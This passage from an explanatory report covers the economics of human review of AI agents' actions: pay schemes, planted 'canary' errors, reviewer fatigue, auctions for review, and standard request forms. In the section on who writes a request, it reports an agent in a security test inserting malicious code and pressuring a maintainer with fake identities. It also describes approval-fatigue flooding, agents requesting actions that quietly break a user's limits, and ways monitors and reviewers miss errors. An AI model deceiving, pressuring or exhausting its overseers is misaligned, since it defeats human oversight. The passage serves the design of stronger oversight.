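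R × (1 − p × (1 − e))

A little more effort raises this pay at a rate of p × R and raises the cost at a rate of e, so the reviewer chooses e = p × R.

If the AI is 99% accurate (p = 0.01), the overseer must pay 80 per correct answer to get an effort of 0.8 from the reviewer. The reviewer would then earn 79.84 on average by reading carefully and 79.20 by approving everything unread, a difference of only 0.64.

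Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p when pay is linear in accuracy. Under any other rule that rewards accuracy, it grows at least as fast as log(1/p), provided the reviewer is indifferent to risk. These bounds apply to the spot checks in the previous section if reviewers start from an AI's answer. When that answer is almost always right, careful and lazy reviewers get nearly the same score.

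These results assume that pay can't be negative, which rules out a fine of 80 for each missed error. Such a fine would produce the same effort and take only 0.16 per item from a careful reviewer on average, but few people would accept the job. The proof for non-linear rules also assumes that one rule must work at every error rate. An overseer who knows that p is 0.01 could pay 255 for each batch of 500 answers without a mistake. Full effort would then be the reviewer's best choice, and the overseer would pay about 0.51 per answer, but would need to know all 500 correct answers.

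### Planted errors with a bonus

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors. With probability ρ, the overseer replaces the AI's answer with one known to be wrong, and pays a bonus b if the reviewer corrects it. The reviewer doesn't know which items are planted, so has to read them all with the same care. In the simple model above, the best effort is

e = ρ × b

The AI's accuracy doesn't appear in this formula, so the average bonus the overseer pays doesn't depend on it. If 5% of items are planted and the bonus is 16, the effort is 0.8 and the overseer pays an average of 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 per item.

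| AI accuracy | Average pay per item when paying for accuracy | Average bonus per item with planted errors | Bonus paid per real error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.84 | 0.64 | 8.4 |
| 99% | 79.84 | 0.64 | 84 |
| 99.9% | 799.84 | 0.64 | 842 |

The last column still grows because a reviewer has to read more items to find each real error. At 99% accuracy, 100 items contain about one real error and five planted ones. Planted errors make careful reading affordable, but the overseer should still stop checking when errors are so rare or harmless that p × d × L is less than the cost of the check.

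The method fails if reviewers can recognise planted errors before making an effort. Their effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be planted. If they put this at 4% instead of 5%, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and if they can always tell, it falls to zero. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest planting the AI's own past mistakes, which look like any other output. An overseer who doesn't have enough of these can alter correct answers, but the alterations have to resemble natural errors.

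The position paper calls planted errors "canaries" and cites research on airport baggage screening, where they have long been used. It suggests that a reviewer who misses a canary could be given a break, rotated or retrained. It also warns that planting errors is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

### How many errors to plant

Each planted item uses a check that could have gone to real work. Planting 1% of items with a bonus of 80 produces the same effort, at the same average cost, as planting 5% with a bonus of 16. An overseer who can set any bonus should therefore plant few errors and pay a large bonus for each one caught. In practice, the bonus has a limit, and rare, large bonuses motivate reviewers who dislike risk less than frequent, small ones do.

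Yin and colleagues work out the best rate for an overseer who wants to estimate an average, such as the share of answers that are correct. Let w be the fixed pay per item. If planted items take no extra work to prepare, the best rate for a given bonus is

ρ = (√(w² + w × b²) − w) / b²

The table shows the result for a budget of 1,000 and fixed pay of 0.64.

| Bonus | Share planted | Effort | Planted items | Real items |
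|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.4% | 0.66 | 153 | 781 |
| 16 | 4.8% | 0.76 | 39 | 781 |

With the smaller bonus, the reviewer does the same number of real checks but does them less carefully. The overseer still uses the square-root rule described earlier to choose which items to review, while the bonus and the planting rate determine how many the budget covers.

In tests, this method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to produce equally precise estimates on a US post-election survey, and about 70% less on a protein dataset. It also beat them when reviewers underestimated the planting rate by a fifth, or made only 25% to 75% of the expected effort. But the reviewers were simulated and their effort followed the model's own formula, so the method could achieve these savings in practice if people respond to bonuses roughly as the theory assumes.

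### A price that rises with load

If reviewers tire, each request makes the other checks less reliable. Suppose the overseer of the four agents has no fixed limit on slots, but the reviewer's detection rate falls with each check after the second, and the lower rate applies to the whole session.

| Outputs checked | Detection rate | Gross value | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 0.8 | 400 | 360 |
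| C, A and B | 0.7 | 455 | 395 |
| C, A, B and D | 0.5 | 375 | 295 |

Adding B's check lowers the value of the other two by 50, so B should pay 50 plus 20 for the reviewer's time. B's check is worth 105, so B should still request it. Adding D's check lowers the value of the others by 130, and it is worth only 50. With a fixed fee of 20, D would request the check anyway, and the overseer would lose 100 after counting the reviewer's time. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction can charge the right amount, but only if the overseer recalculates the detection rate for each set of checks. The overseer can plant errors to measure how quickly that rate falls during a session.

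Turan simulated a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews. When every action was sent to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a perfect reviewer, it was best to send almost everything. The best share for real reviewers could be quite different.

Flooding reviewers with requests harms other agents even if they keep their slots, because a tired reviewer checks their work less carefully. An attacker may want this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. An auction that charges only the winners doesn't prevent these attacks if a person has to read the losing requests too. The overseer should either let software sort the requests or charge for each one that reaches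 a person.

### Who writes the request

An agent that writes its own request can influence the reviewer's decision. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer caught the attempt.

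Agents can also become persuasive without anyone planning it. According to the position paper, tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

The overseer should therefore set a standard form for requests and fill it in from records the agent can't edit. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested such a form in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks harmless but contains the raw invoices. The form quotes the user's original instruction, names the exact file and recipient, and states that the file was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the evidence.

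Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four displays. The table leaves out a display that added only the technical details of the action.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Fixed form | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

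Most of the improvement came from giving the volunteers more facts. The log and the form contained the same facts, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the form. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers were probably more alert than reviewers who rarely see an error.

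### Better tools instead of prices

An overseer might get more from better tools than from any system of prices. In Anthropic's study, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%, and its performance didn't decline during a session. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in that test. Hossain and colleagues used the monitor behind their form to block actions automatically, which cut one agent's rate of unsafe outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0%.

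Even a mediocre AI check can help a good reviewer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a hazard only 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4).

But people and AI often miss the same errors. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that Anthropic's automatic check missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

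AI assistance can also make people less careful. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looked for visual defects in games. When the AI missed a defect, testers who used it were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those working alone. Giving the assisted testers background knowledge raised their accuracy to 35.7%.

Better displays also take time. If one request in ten is unsafe, a reviewer using Hossain and colleagues' short description can make about 220 decisions in an hour and catch ten unsafe requests. With the fixed form, the reviewer can make about 108 decisions and catch eight. The form catches more only when reviewers have time to read every request properly, so it works best after an allocation rule has picked out the important ones.

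For clear-cut dangers, the overseer should still install an automatic check before designing a market for human attention, because the check is cheaper and catches far more. Reviewers will then see fewer errors, and those will probably be harder to spot. If an automatic check removes 89% of the errors from an AI that is 99% accurate, the error rate falls to 0.11%, and paying reviewers for accuracy would cost nine times as much to get the same effort from them. A bonus for catching planted errors would cost the same as before, and the best errors to plant would be ones the automatic check had missed.
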